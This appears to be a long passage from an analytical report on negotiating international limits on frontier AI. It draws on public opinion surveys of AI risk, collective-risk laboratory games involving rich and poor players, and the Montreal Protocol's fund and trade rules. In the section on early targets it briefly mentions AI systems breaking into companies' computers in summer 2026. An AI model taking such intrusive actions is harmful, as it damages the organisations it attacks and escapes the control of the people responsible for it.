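Online surveys reach few of the people whose poverty is supposed to make them tolerant of risk. Stanford HAI cautions that the Nigerians in the Melbourne study were disproportionately urban and better educated than the population. More than 80 percent of the employees it surveyed in India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work. When Pew interviewed people face to face in both countries in early 2025, fewer than half of Indian adults had heard or read even a little about AI, and only 14 percent had heard or read a lot.

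Gillespie and colleagues found that the gap between emerging and advanced economies remained among the people they surveyed after they controlled for age and education, but this does not show how people without internet access would have answered. Pew's face-to-face interviews suggest that enthusiasm in emerging economies is much weaker outside the online panels. In 2025, slightly more Nigerians and Indians were mainly concerned than mainly excited, and between a fifth and a quarter of people in both countries gave no answer. Pew also asked a different question, so the difference in results may not be due entirely to who was sampled.

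Across Pew's 25 countries, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose with GDP per person (a correlation of 0.81). Pew's Moira Fagan linked greater awareness to a stronger belief that AI would eliminate jobs, The News International reports. Some of the calm in poorer countries may therefore disappear as people there learn more. But it could also grow as they use AI more, since Gallup found more trust and more positive feelings among people who used AI more often. Diego-Rosell says Gallup's survey cannot show whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or comfortable people choose to use it.

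Better samples are possible. The United Nations Development Programme's *2025 AI Survey Methodology* describes a study of about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries. It used telephone interviews in 19 of them, including Bangladesh, Nigeria, Pakistan and the Comoros, but not in Germany or the United States. Gallup also tested whether people who had never used AI could answer questions about their attitudes to it, and found that many had thought-out views. One non-user in India explained that AI tools improve as they receive more training data. Surveys should not leave out people in poor countries just because they may know little about frontier AI.

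The wording of a question can change the answer as much as the choice of country. Ipsos found that more than 60 percent of South Koreans expected AI to create more jobs than it eliminated, according to Stanford HAI. A year later, Pew found that 76 percent expected the opposite. Stanford HAI reports that 31 percent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, while Pew found in March 2025 that 44 percent trusted it to do so effectively. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found that many people choose a middle answer when offered one. In Pew's latest American survey, 37 percent chose the middle answer and 9 percent were mainly excited. Roser still found more negative than positive views in all five surveys, so a survey can be a fair guide to which way opinion leans even if its exact percentages are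 unreliable.

Opinion also changes quickly. In 2024, 39 percent of Americans told Public First that AI would make society better and 34 percent that it would make it worse, a positive balance of 5 points. By 2026, the American balance was one of the most negative. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, it fell from plus 4 points to minus 13 between 2025 and 2026. Opinion could shift this much several times during a ten-year treaty negotiation.

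### Democracy and acceptance

Income may not be the main reason people in emerging economies accept AI more readily. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares the averages from the 47 countries with the Economist Intelligence Unit's democracy index and finds lower acceptance in more democratic countries. Controlling for democracy reduced the difference between emerging and advanced economies by 35 to 40 percent. After further controls for income, age, education and knowledge of AI, the remaining difference was small or statistically insignificant.

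Kiss and Rosa-García found that the relationship with democracy held when they left out China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt, and when they used democracy scores from 2017, before the AI boom. But the relationship is not very large. With all the controls included, a country that scores five points higher on the democracy index scores about 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on a seven-point scale of acceptance or perceived trustworthiness. The sample of 47 countries is also small for so many controls, and Kiss and Rosa-García warn that the correlation does not prove causation.

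People who are used to opaque decisions by the state may demand fewer explanations from a machine, or may be more willing to defer to authority in general. Another possibility is that people in authoritarian countries hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes, even in an online survey. If acceptance of AI comes from deference to the state, a side payment such as cheap computing power may have little effect on it, but a change in the government's position could have a large one.

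### Asking about the risk itself

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which asked 933 Australians to weigh stated chances of catastrophe against stated benefits. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support delays of as long as 50 years.

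For benefits on that scale, the typical Australian would accept a risk of around 1 percent at most. Bostrom's formula would allow up to 33 percent for the 20 extra years alone. The survey gives some support to Häggström's guess that most people would refuse the gambles that such calculations recommend. People might accept even less risk of extinction, because Noetel's examples of catastrophe are biological weapons and nuclear strikes, which could kill vast numbers of people without causing extinction.

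The support for a ten-year delay is easier to reconcile with the economic models. In one version of Jones's model, AI makes consumption infinite and the curvature of utility is 2. A new calculation with his formula shows that, under these assumptions, waiting ten years for this reduction in risk is worthwhile at effective discount rates of 1 or 2 percent and falls just short at 5 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, the wait is not worthwhile at any of these rates. Someone who mainly expects AI to make people richer can therefore support the delay without being unusually cautious. To support it while expecting AI to save millions of lives, a person would need to be more averse to catastrophe than the model assumes.

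Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Ninety-four percent of respondents said AI should be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of dying is about 1 in 30 million per flight. If only half refused the 1 percent gamble, more than 40 percent of the sample demanded airline-grade safety without ruling out a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. People may answer differently when a question mentions benefits, or they may not think of 1 percent as a large number. Respondents can also support a 50-year delay in a survey without giving anything up, but a real delay would harm people waiting for a cure.

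Australia also had the highest level of concern in Pew's 2026 survey, at 53 percent, so its answers probably lie toward the cautious end of the range. Australians split almost evenly on the 1 percent gamble, and the two halves of that sample could well differ more from each other than the average Australian does from the average Indian.

Comparable figures from poorer countries would be far more useful to negotiators than another poll on excitement. Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling* catalogues 1,785 survey questions from 50 countries, including two groups of questions about extinction from AI. One group covers a single country and the other covers two. Both are about how likely or worrying extinction is, and neither covers what people would accept in return. Researchers could survey people in Nigeria or Bangladesh using the same 1 percent risk and the same benefits, but vary whether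 the respondent's own country received those benefits. They could also ask how much money or access would make a ten-year delay acceptable, which would show whether there is a bargaining range.

Ehret has shown that researchers can study such trade-offs in countries at different income levels. He showed people in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China descriptions of AI systems with varying features, and measured how much each feature affected support for restricting or prohibiting the system. Both the economic effects and the ethical features of a system strongly affected people's choices. Countries differed considerably in how people weighed ethical concerns against economic ones when considering a ban.

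Economic gains can therefore change what people want a government to allow, and side payments rely on this effect. But the experiment was about the kind of ethical concerns raised by AI already in use, such as privacy and discrimination. People who would accept less privacy in exchange for more jobs may not accept a chance of extinction.

### Gambles with money

*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk et al., 2018) reports the Global Preferences Survey, which measured attitudes to risk among 80,000 people in 76 countries, many of them poor, without mentioning AI. Respondents chose between a lottery and various sure payments, all hypothetical, and rated their own willingness to take risks. They also made similar choices between money now and money later, which measured their patience. People in richer countries tended to be more patient, and attitudes varied much more within countries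 than between them.

In *All over the map*, L'Haridon and Vieider (2019) offered lotteries for real money to almost 3,000 students in 30 countries and found that students in poorer countries were generally willing to take more risk. This fits the idea that poor countries would gamble on AI, but students are rarely among a poor country's poorest people, and there are good reasons not to apply the result to extinction.

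Choices between lotteries show how much people value a little more money compared with a little less, which is what the curvature of utility describes. The highest extinction risk a person would accept also depends on how much they value being alive, which these lotteries don't measure because only money is at stake. The studies of how people value their lives are more relevant, and overall they suggested little or no gap between rich and poor countries.

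Unlike an AI catastrophe, a lottery also has known odds, and a person can decline to play. Someone might bet a week's wages on a coin toss and still object to a stranger betting their children's lives at much better odds. The finding about patience doesn't establish how much AI risk a country would tolerate either, since patience can make a country more or less cautious.

### Publics and their governments

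Governments do not always negotiate for what their citizens want. The clearest case is the United States, where the public is among the most negative in the world about AI and the president has rejected any international scheme to govern it. In another poll reported by Stanford HAI, 41 percent of Americans thought federal regulation would not go far enough, while 27 percent thought it would go too far. Noetel found greater concern about weak regulation in Australia, where 74 percent worried more about too little regulation than about too much.

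In Pew's survey of 25 countries, 89 percent of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI effectively, the highest share of any country, compared with 22 percent of Greeks. A government with that much trust could probably accept or refuse a limit on AI risk without much opposition at home, so India's position in a negotiation may depend little on how its citizens feel about risk.

People also disagree about which foreign power they trust to regulate AI. Across the 25 countries in 2025, a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to do so effectively, 37 percent trusted the United States, and 27 percent trusted China. But in seven middle-income countries that Pew surveyed in 2026, China led with 43 percent, followed by the United States with 35 percent and the European Union with 34 percent. Bangladesh, Pakistan, Malaysia and Sri Lanka were among those that preferred China. An agreement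 that relied on any one of the three to enforce limits would therefore face distrust in some countries.

Shared oversight looks more popular. Gillespie and colleagues found that a clear majority in each of the 47 countries they surveyed supported international law and regulation for AI, including the countries where people were most enthusiastic about the technology. Respondents did not have to say how strict the rules should be or what they would give up for them.

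## Laboratory games in which rich and poor players must avert a shared loss

Players in laboratory games, unlike survey respondents, pay for safety with real money. If the group pays too little, all the players risk losing what they have left. Most of these games are modeled on climate negotiations, but the design fits any shared danger that people must give something up to prevent. Some versions make half the players richer than the rest, and a few let the rich pay the poor.

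### Six players and a target

The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the standard version, the collective-risk game, in 2008. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account and then sees what the others gave. Nobody gets this money back. If the account holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, a random draw decides whether they all lose it.

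A player who gives €2 every round ends up with €20. Whether giving that much is worthwhile depends on the chance of loss. Milinski and his colleagues set this chance at three levels, with ten groups at each.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Average payout if nobody gives | Payout if everyone gives €2 a round | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
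| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk of loss was 90 percent, paying was clearly worthwhile, yet half of the groups failed to raise enough. A player who expects the others to fall short should give nothing, since the money would be wasted, while one who expects them to cover any gap can save money by giving less.

When the chance of loss was 10 percent, gambling was the better choice. Someone who cares only about the average payout should give up a share of their money only if that share is smaller than the chance of losing everything, so a 3 percent danger would justify giving up at most 3 percent, not half. People will pay far more to protect their lives than their winnings. But cooperation in this game depended on a high chance of loss that everyone accepted as fact, and governments have no agreed figure for AI.

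### When some players start richer

In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran the game with 240 students in Magdeburg, Germany, setting the chance of loss at 50 percent. The computer made every player's choices for the first three rounds. In half of the 40 groups, three players gave nothing and three gave €4 in each of these rounds, so the "rich" began the fourth round with €40 and the "poor" with €28. In the other groups, everyone gave €2 a round.

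The unequal groups still needed €84, but they had a bargaining range. A rich player could expect €20 from gambling and so could give up to €20 without being worse off, while a poor player could give up to €14. Together, the six could give up to €102. But if they split the €84 equally, at €14 each, the rich would get the entire gain from cooperating and the poor would do no better than by gambling.

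Without pledges, 2 of the 10 unequal groups reached the target, compared with 5 of the 10 equal ones. In the remaining groups, players could twice announce how much they intended to give, and 6 of 10 unequal groups and 7 of 10 equal groups succeeded. The pledges were not binding, but after the second announcement, groups gave on average within €1 of what they had promised.

The rich players' first free move predicted the result well. They gave an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, successful groups had evened out the unequal start, whereas in failing groups the poor had given €18.17 each and the rich only €12.83. Ninety percent of the poor players agreed afterwards that the rich should give more in the later rounds, but only 62 percent of the rich did. These results suggest that poorer players will not make up for rich ones who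 hold back. They don't prove that a first move by rich countries would lead others to follow, because the groups whose rich players gave more at first may simply have been more generous overall.

With only ten groups per version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 5 against 2 about a third of the time. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, tested 510 students in 85 groups and found no sign that inequality did any harm. A group that missed its €120 target faced a two-in-three chance that each player would lose part of their remaining money, normally 75 percent.

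| What differed between players | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 38% |
| Starting money (€48 or €32) | 21 | 57% |
| Share lost in a disaster (60% or 90%) | 21 | 67% |
| Both, with the poor losing 90% | 22 | 59% |

Only the gap between 67 and 38 percent came close to statistical significance (p = 0.06). It is still surprising that more than half of the groups in the last row succeeded, because Waichman and colleagues had predicted that these groups would do worst. The six players in each group could expect to take home about €125 in total if nobody gave anything, but only €120 if they reached the target exactly, so the bargaining range was empty for players who cared only about average payouts. An ordinary dislike of risk would not have made paying worthwhile for everyone, so many of the rich players probably paid because they thought it fair.

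In successful groups whose players started with different amounts of money, the rich gave 61 percent of the total, almost exactly in proportion to their wealth. When only the potential losses differed, the players with more to lose gave 52 percent. Successful groups were fairly consistent in treating wealth, but not vulnerability, as a reason to pay more. If governments felt the same way, they would not expect a country with weak hospitals to pay more for protection against an engineered pandemic just because it would suffer more.

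Waichman and colleagues cite two other experiments, one in which unequal wealth cut the success rate from 87 to 62 percent and one in which it raised the rate from 60 to 70 percent. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports that poor players contributed a disproportionate share. Groups with the same inequality can succeed or fail, depending partly on how they divide the cost, so these results do not show that inequality dooms an agreement.

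### Early targets and small disasters

An early deadline can encourage rich players to help. In one experiment with 57 groups, rich players had €40 to spend and poor players had €20, and their separate savings were at stake. A group of six poor players could reach the €120 target only by spending every euro, and no such group reached it. All the groups of rich players did, as did about 60 percent of the mixed groups.

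Other groups in the same experiment also had to collect €60 by the halfway point or risk a series of smaller losses. Rich players in mixed groups then gave more than they did in all-rich groups, and they made up much of what the poor players could not afford. Almost all the mixed groups met the early target, and two thirds reached the final one, only slightly more than without the early deadline.

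A larger experiment suggests that the smaller losses themselves do little to help groups reach the final target. Milinski and Innocenti, in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, set 60 groups an intermediate target every second round and fined every player in a group that missed one. Thirty control groups had only the final target. The fined groups reached it about as often as the control groups, even when the fines rose from £1 to £16. Of the 540 players, 190 gave less than an equal share. The others usually made up the shortfall unless four or five of the six players in a group gave too little.

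On this evidence, governments should not count on a few AI accidents to produce an agreement. But the players already knew the odds of the final loss, so they learned nothing about the danger from a fine. Governments can learn about the danger from a real accident, as they did when AI systems broke into companies' computers in the summer of 2026.

### Letting the rich pay the poor

Greiff and Kempa (2023) found in *Avoiding Catastrophic Climate Change* that side payments worked well in an experiment. Players in groups of four differed in wealth, and the poor could contribute to the group's target more cheaply, as poor countries can often cut emissions more cheaply than rich ones. A group that missed the target had a 90 percent chance of losing everything. In the main version, the rich players could vote to transfer some of their money to the poor.

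Kempa (2025), in *It's not just Charity*, reports that in an experiment with almost 1,000 participants, the option to make transfers raised the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points. The poor then contributed more, so the group reached its target more cheaply. On average, even the rich came out ahead, because the lower risk of disaster was worth more to them than the money they gave away. Feige and Ehrhart, in *Voting and transfer payments in a threshold public goods game*, also found that transfers shifted contributions to players with lower costs and evened out payoffs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Financial incentives to poor countries promote net emissions reductions*, found that the poor cut emissions more when the rich paid them, even without binding enforcement.

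That success came partly from the difference in costs, which may not exist with AI. A poor country can protect a forest cheaply and everyone benefits, but it can't cheaply make a laboratory in California safer. A side payment for AI safety would mainly buy the consent of a country that could otherwise build or host a dangerous system, so the added safety alone would have to justify the payment.

The form of payment also matters more for AI than it did in these games. Players who received money could only keep it or spend it on protection, but a country that received advanced chips could use them in ways that make disaster more likely. Access to finished AI systems, or money for hospitals and power grids, would carry less of that risk.

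Greiff and Kempa also tested transfers that were not tied to climate spending, which may be about as effective at getting groups to the target, though less cost-efficient. This is mildly encouraging for the UN's proposed capacity fund, which would provide money without requiring limits on AI. But the poor players had their own reason to contribute because they faced the same 90 percent chance of losing everything, and a government that considers the danger imaginary would not have that reason.

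### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In all the games so far, players knew exactly how much they had to collect. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment in which the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested what happens when players don't know. Groups of ten players bought chips to prevent a disaster that would cost each of them €15. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip also paid €0.05 to each member of the group.

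In some groups, the players knew that 150 chips would keep them safe. In others, they knew only that the safe number lay within a certain range, with every number in it equally likely. The middle column of the table is a new calculation, based on these payoffs, of what one more €1 chip was worth to the person buying it.

| Number of chips needed | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
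|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05, if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

When everyone knows that the group needs 150 chips and it has exactly 150, a player who holds one back saves €1 but causes a €15 loss, so nobody wants to. When the safe number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each player is tempted to hold back, because keeping a chip still saves €1 but raises the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which costs the player about €0.15 on average. The group loses, because the missing chip was worth €0.20 to each of ten people, or €2 in all. Cooperation collapsed at about the point where a chip cost its buyer more than it was worth to them.

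Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not have this effect, as Barrett and Dannenberg had found in an earlier experiment. Suppose players know they need 150 chips, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Falling one chip short still costs €15 on average, so they have almost the same reason to buy the last one.

These results suggest that not knowing where the danger begins could be a bigger obstacle to cooperation than the questions governments mostly argue about, which are how bad an AI catastrophe would be and how likely it is. A company deciding whether to train a slightly more capable model resembles a player deciding about one more chip. The company gets much of the gain, while everyone bears the small increase in danger. An agreed capability threshold does not remove this temptation, because everybody knows that negotiators chose the line and that a system just beyond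 it will probably do no harm.

A penalty could restore the incentive that a known danger point provides. If a builder that crossed the threshold was sure to lose access to chips or foreign markets, it would weigh its gain against the whole penalty rather than against a slightly higher chance of catastrophe. But other countries would have to detect the violation and be willing to punish it, which no player in these games had to do.

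Better evidence about the target could also help, if it is precise enough. Hurlstone and colleagues ran the six-player game with 40 groups in Australia, where missing the target meant players were certain to lose 90 percent of their remaining money. When players knew the target was $120, 90 percent of groups collected that much. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, 30 percent did. Of the groups told halfway through that the target lay between $84 and $156, 40 percent collected $120. With a narrower range of $108 to $132, 70 percent did, although with ten groups per version the improvement over groups given no warning was not statistically significant. The average group given the narrower range collected $124, which was $8 short of eliminating the risk and left about a one-in-three chance of disaster.

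AI researchers are far from being able to give a warning that precise. They have no single scale of capability on which to mark a range. Xue Lan said in Hong Kong that companies may not know when a model will exceed its boundaries, which suggests that a warning could come too late. Formal agreement may partly make up for this lack of knowledge. In another game with an uncertain danger point, groups could vote on how much each member should give, and a plan passed only if everyone accepted it. The votes were not binding, but groups that agreed often chose the best total and mostly kept to it. Groups that failed to agree did worse than groups that had no vote, so a consensus process also carries a risk.

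### One builder is enough

In these games, only total contributions matter, so a generous player can make up for a selfish one. Restraint on frontier AI doesn't add up this way, because a single actor that goes ahead (a "free driver" in Weitzman's sense) can endanger everyone. The success rates above therefore look optimistic for AI. But an agreement to stop building frontier AI needs the cooperation of only the few countries that can build it, and a small group is easier to monitor than the whole world.

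The players also had no rivals. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, added competition and told participants they were developing AI. In each round, each member of a pair chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback for a player who won or tied the race, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

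Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and players who had fallen behind tended to choose it more than those who were ahead. The finding about falling behind is less certain because it came from an unplanned analysis and was statistically significant in only one of two main versions.

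The setback hit only the player who took the risk, so the experiment does not show how people race toward a shared catastrophe. It still casts doubt on the idea that risk cutoffs alone explain how nations behave. A cautious country that was losing a race might cut corners, and proof that its rival had also slowed down would reassure it more than money would.

Most of the players were students, and in the German experiments a computer made equally comfortable people rich or poor by assigning them different sums. Real poverty might change their choices, since students from poorer countries took more risk in the lottery experiments in 30 countries. A closer test would have students in, for example, Lagos and Berlin play together. The 2020 experiment *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped even culturally mixed groups, though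 committed free riders ignored it.

Milinski thinks the basic interaction in his game matches the one at climate conferences, and warned that "it could be a huge mistake to dismiss our findings", according to the Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?*. The game's incentives probably carry over to real negotiations better than the percentages in its results. Players risk a few dozen euros that the experimenters gave them that day, so they may gamble more freely than a government would with its citizens' lives. Players who lose can also come back the following week and try a different strategy, which governments could not do after a severe enough AI catastrophe.

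## The ozone treaty, which paid developing countries to join

Laboratory groups did better when rich players could pay poor ones. Governments tried such payments in 1990 under the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The main chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap and stable gases used in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. Governments adopted the protocol in 1987, but China and India stayed out until its members offered money as well as extra time to comply.

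### What each side stood to lose

Rich countries had released most of the CFCs, and they also had a lot to fear from ozone loss. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records that ozone over central Europe and Canada was thinning by nearly 0.5 percent a year, about twice as fast as near the equator. In Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, one member cites a UN estimate that every 1 percent of ozone lost would cause 3 percent more skin cancers and blind another 100,000 people. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the original treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer.

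Down To Earth's *Measure for measure* points out that India and other developing countries had used very little CFC until the 1980s. Their people were only starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. A healthy ozone layer would benefit them too, but giving up CFCs meant paying for more expensive substitutes, foreign companies' patents, and new equipment in factories that were often only a few years old. One developing country told the 1990 meeting that it had already turned investors away because of its CFC quota.

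The treaty's 60 members accounted for more than 90 percent of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals, so they could cut current use without China and India, but they could not stop future growth in the two countries' use. If the 2 billion people in China and India had each used 0.3 kilograms of CFCs a year, far less than people in rich countries did, the total would have been 600,000 tonnes, more than half of world use in 1986.

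### The terms agreed in London

The original treaty already allowed developing countries more time. The 1987 text of *Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, let a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year delay each cut by ten years, provided it stayed below that level. China and India did not think this was enough. India's delegate later said the original text discriminated against developing countries.

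In London in June 1990, the members agreed to end CFC production and use by 2000 instead of halving them. Developing countries would follow ten years later. To pay for their phase-out, the members set up the Multilateral Fund. Rich countries finance it according to their usual shares of the UN budget, with no country paying more than 25 percent. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision II/8* commits the fund to meeting "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance, the extra costs a country has only because of the treaty. The money had to come on top of existing aid.

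The fund started with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and the members agreed to add up to $80 million as more countries joined. Britain likewise pledged at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. China joined on June 14, 1991, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991), and within days the members raised the fund to $200 million, as Hansard (1991) records. India's entry on June 19, 1992, the date given in Chronicle India's *ratification of kigali amendment to montreal protocol*, took the fund to the full $240 million.

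The American share of that was $60 million over three years, or 0.3 percent of what the treaty was already expected to cost the United States.

Developing countries also share control of the fund equally with richer countries, and each group has seven seats on its Executive Committee. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither group can outvote the other. The treaty's members decide questions about the fund by the same rule. They have always reached consensus, though at a meeting in 2026 the Ozone Secretariat recorded a warning that a contested committee seat might force the first vote under the treaty. The arrangement resembles the real part in making the rules that Barbados asked for on AI, and it required no extra money from the donors.

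China and India got only part of what they wanted on technology. Chris Patten, the British minister who chaired the London meeting, told Parliament that governments could not guarantee technology transfers because they did not own the technology. Instead, they offered developing countries a right to complain. Under the amended text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*, developing countries' compliance "will depend upon" the effective supply of finance and technology. If a country has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because that help was inadequate, it can notify the other members. They must then discuss the problem at their next meeting, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country in the meantime.

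This gave both sides some protection. Donors paid in installments as factories converted, rather than all in advance. Recipients could lawfully fall behind if the money did not arrive, which was a realistic worry because by June 1991 the fund had received only $12.7 million of the $53 million due that year.

### The price of converting a factory

Suppose a factory makes 200,000 refrigerators a year with CFCs. The numbers below are invented, but the categories come from the list the members adopted in London.

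| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| New equipment for foam and refrigerant | $1,500,000 |
| Patents, new designs and license fees | $250,000 |
| Retraining | $50,000 |
| Dearer chemicals, at $1 per refrigerator for two years | $400,000 |
| Savings from lower energy use and less waste | −$200,000 |
| Incremental cost | $2,000,000 |

The fund would pay the owner $2 million, which is $10 for each refrigerator in one year's output. It would not pay for a second production line added at the same time, because the treaty did not require the expansion. It would pay the higher chemical costs only for a transition period. The costs must also be "agreed", and the two sides could argue over how much of the $1.5 million is extra, because an owner whose machines are worn out would soon have bought new ones anyway. For a project above $500,000, the Executive Committee has to approve the agreed amount.

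This rule sets the payment at the bottom of the bargaining range. In the earlier example, where any payment between $10 billion and $25 billion would have worked, the recipient would get $10 billion. The recipient breaks even financially and gains only the safety, while the donor keeps the rest of the surplus. Donors therefore found the fund inexpensive, though some recipients thought it paid too little.

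### The trade restrictions

Members also agreed to cut trade with countries that stayed out. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4* bans imports of CFCs from non-members from January 1990 and exports to them from January 1993. It also provides for a ban on importing products that contain CFCs, and members promised to discourage sales of technology for making CFCs. Non-members could escape the bans by showing that they complied with the treaty's limits, so the bans penalized using the chemicals more than refusing to sign.

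A large country could still have made CFCs for its own people, but its refrigerator exporters would have lost most of the world market, and producers in member countries had no reason to move abroad to escape the rules. South Korea told the 1991 meeting that drastic cuts could cause unemployment and social unrest, yet it had already passed laws requiring such cuts, before joining the treaty or receiving any money.

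The economist Scott Barrett, who ran the experiments on uncertain danger points, has long stressed these restrictions because they removed the advantage of letting others do the work. The timing suggests that China and India also needed the fund. The treaty had included both the trade restrictions and the grace period since 1987, but neither country joined until it also offered money. China's delegate mentioned the financial support when he explained the decision. Still, the import ban had been in force for only six months when the London meeting ended, and the export ban was more than two years away, so nobody knows whether the threat of trade restrictions alone would eventually have persuaded them to join.

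### A later schedule for hot countries

Companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In Kigali in 2016, members agreed to cut HFCs too. Most rich countries had to start in 2019 and must reach an 85 percent cut by 2036. Developing countries split into two groups. China joined the one with earlier deadlines, while India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states, which are hot and have fast-growing demand for air conditioning, got more time.

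| | Most developing countries | India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states |
|---|---|---|
| Years that set the baseline | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Freeze at the baseline | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Second cut | 30% in 2035 | 20% in 2037 |
| Third cut | 50% in 2040 | 30% in 2042 |
| Final cut | 80% in 2045 | 85% in 2047 |

The later group accepted a slightly deeper final cut in return for the delay. It includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the world's richest countries, so "developing" in this treaty reflects a country's negotiating position as much as its income. AI negotiators would also have to decide whether to treat China as a developing country.

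Governments chose future years for both HFC baselines, so a country could get a looser limit by using more HFCs in those years. The CFC rules had a similar flaw, since they measured developing countries' cuts from their average use in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. By 1993 consumption in the countries with a grace period had risen by 54 percent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 5th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, though much of that was probably ordinary growth. A treaty that capped AI computing power at a percentage of a future year's use would likewise give every country a reason to buy chips quickly.

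India ratified the amendment in September 2021. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The later group's limits have not started yet.

### Arguments over money

The members returned to Kigali in November 2026 to decide the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029. Their technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, as allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports. The Ozone Secretariat announced a total of $695 million, which is 41 to 57 percent of the estimate. That total includes $335 million unspent from earlier years. New contributions will average $120 million a year, almost a third less than the $175.2 million a year that the Ozone Secretariat lists for 2024 to 2026.

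The Secretariat called the result adequate, but many delegates said it did not reflect their real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026). The United States had argued beforehand that the previous budget, a record of almost $1 billion, was too high and that the fund would probably approve projects worth little more than half of it, according to the campaign group EIA. The large carryover gives that argument some support, though money can also go unspent because projects take years to prepare. If the shortfall delays conversions, Article 5 gives developing countries a legitimate excuse to miss their HFC targets.

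An older complaint is that the fund leaves out some of the costs of giving up CFCs. India Environment Portal's *Widening the gap*, an article written ten years after the treaty, objected that substitutes were costly, that CFCs had become more expensive, and that the members had never dealt properly with technology transfer. A grant to convert a factory does not compensate a family that pays more to repair its old refrigerator. At the London meeting, delegates had also worried that a few companies would make "exorbitant profits" from the substitutes. The companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the substitutes, which made these companies easier to win over and made poorer countries suspicious of their motives.

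### Illegal production in eastern China

All countries were supposed to stop making CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010. In 2018 atmospheric scientists led by Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later another team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China had received money from the fund to end production of the gas, but manufacturers of insulating foam had been using it because it was cheap.

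The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Detecting the cheating took about six years and depended on instruments that happened to be downwind. Members still have not closed the monitoring gaps. At the 2026 meeting they discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but could not agree on the terms for host countries, some of which worried about legal liability. Observed emissions of another gas, HFC-23, are still well above what countries report.

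Inspectors would have to look for chips and electricity use to find an illegal AI training run, because it would not leave a chemical in the air. Six years would be far too long to wait for them to detect it.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The treaty has phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to its Secretariat. This was easier than limiting frontier AI would be, for several reasons.

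One was the evidence. By 1990 delegates generally agreed that the ozone layer was in danger, although the science was less settled than people tend to remember. In 1991 the chairman of the scientific panel said that the cause of the latest losses outside the tropics had not been "unequivocally identified". But scientists could measure the ozone getting thinner every year. They could also forecast what each agreement would achieve, which nobody can do for an AI treaty. Patten told Parliament that chlorine in the atmosphere would rise from 3.5 to 5.9 parts per billion by 2040 under the old limits, but fall to about 3 under the new ones.

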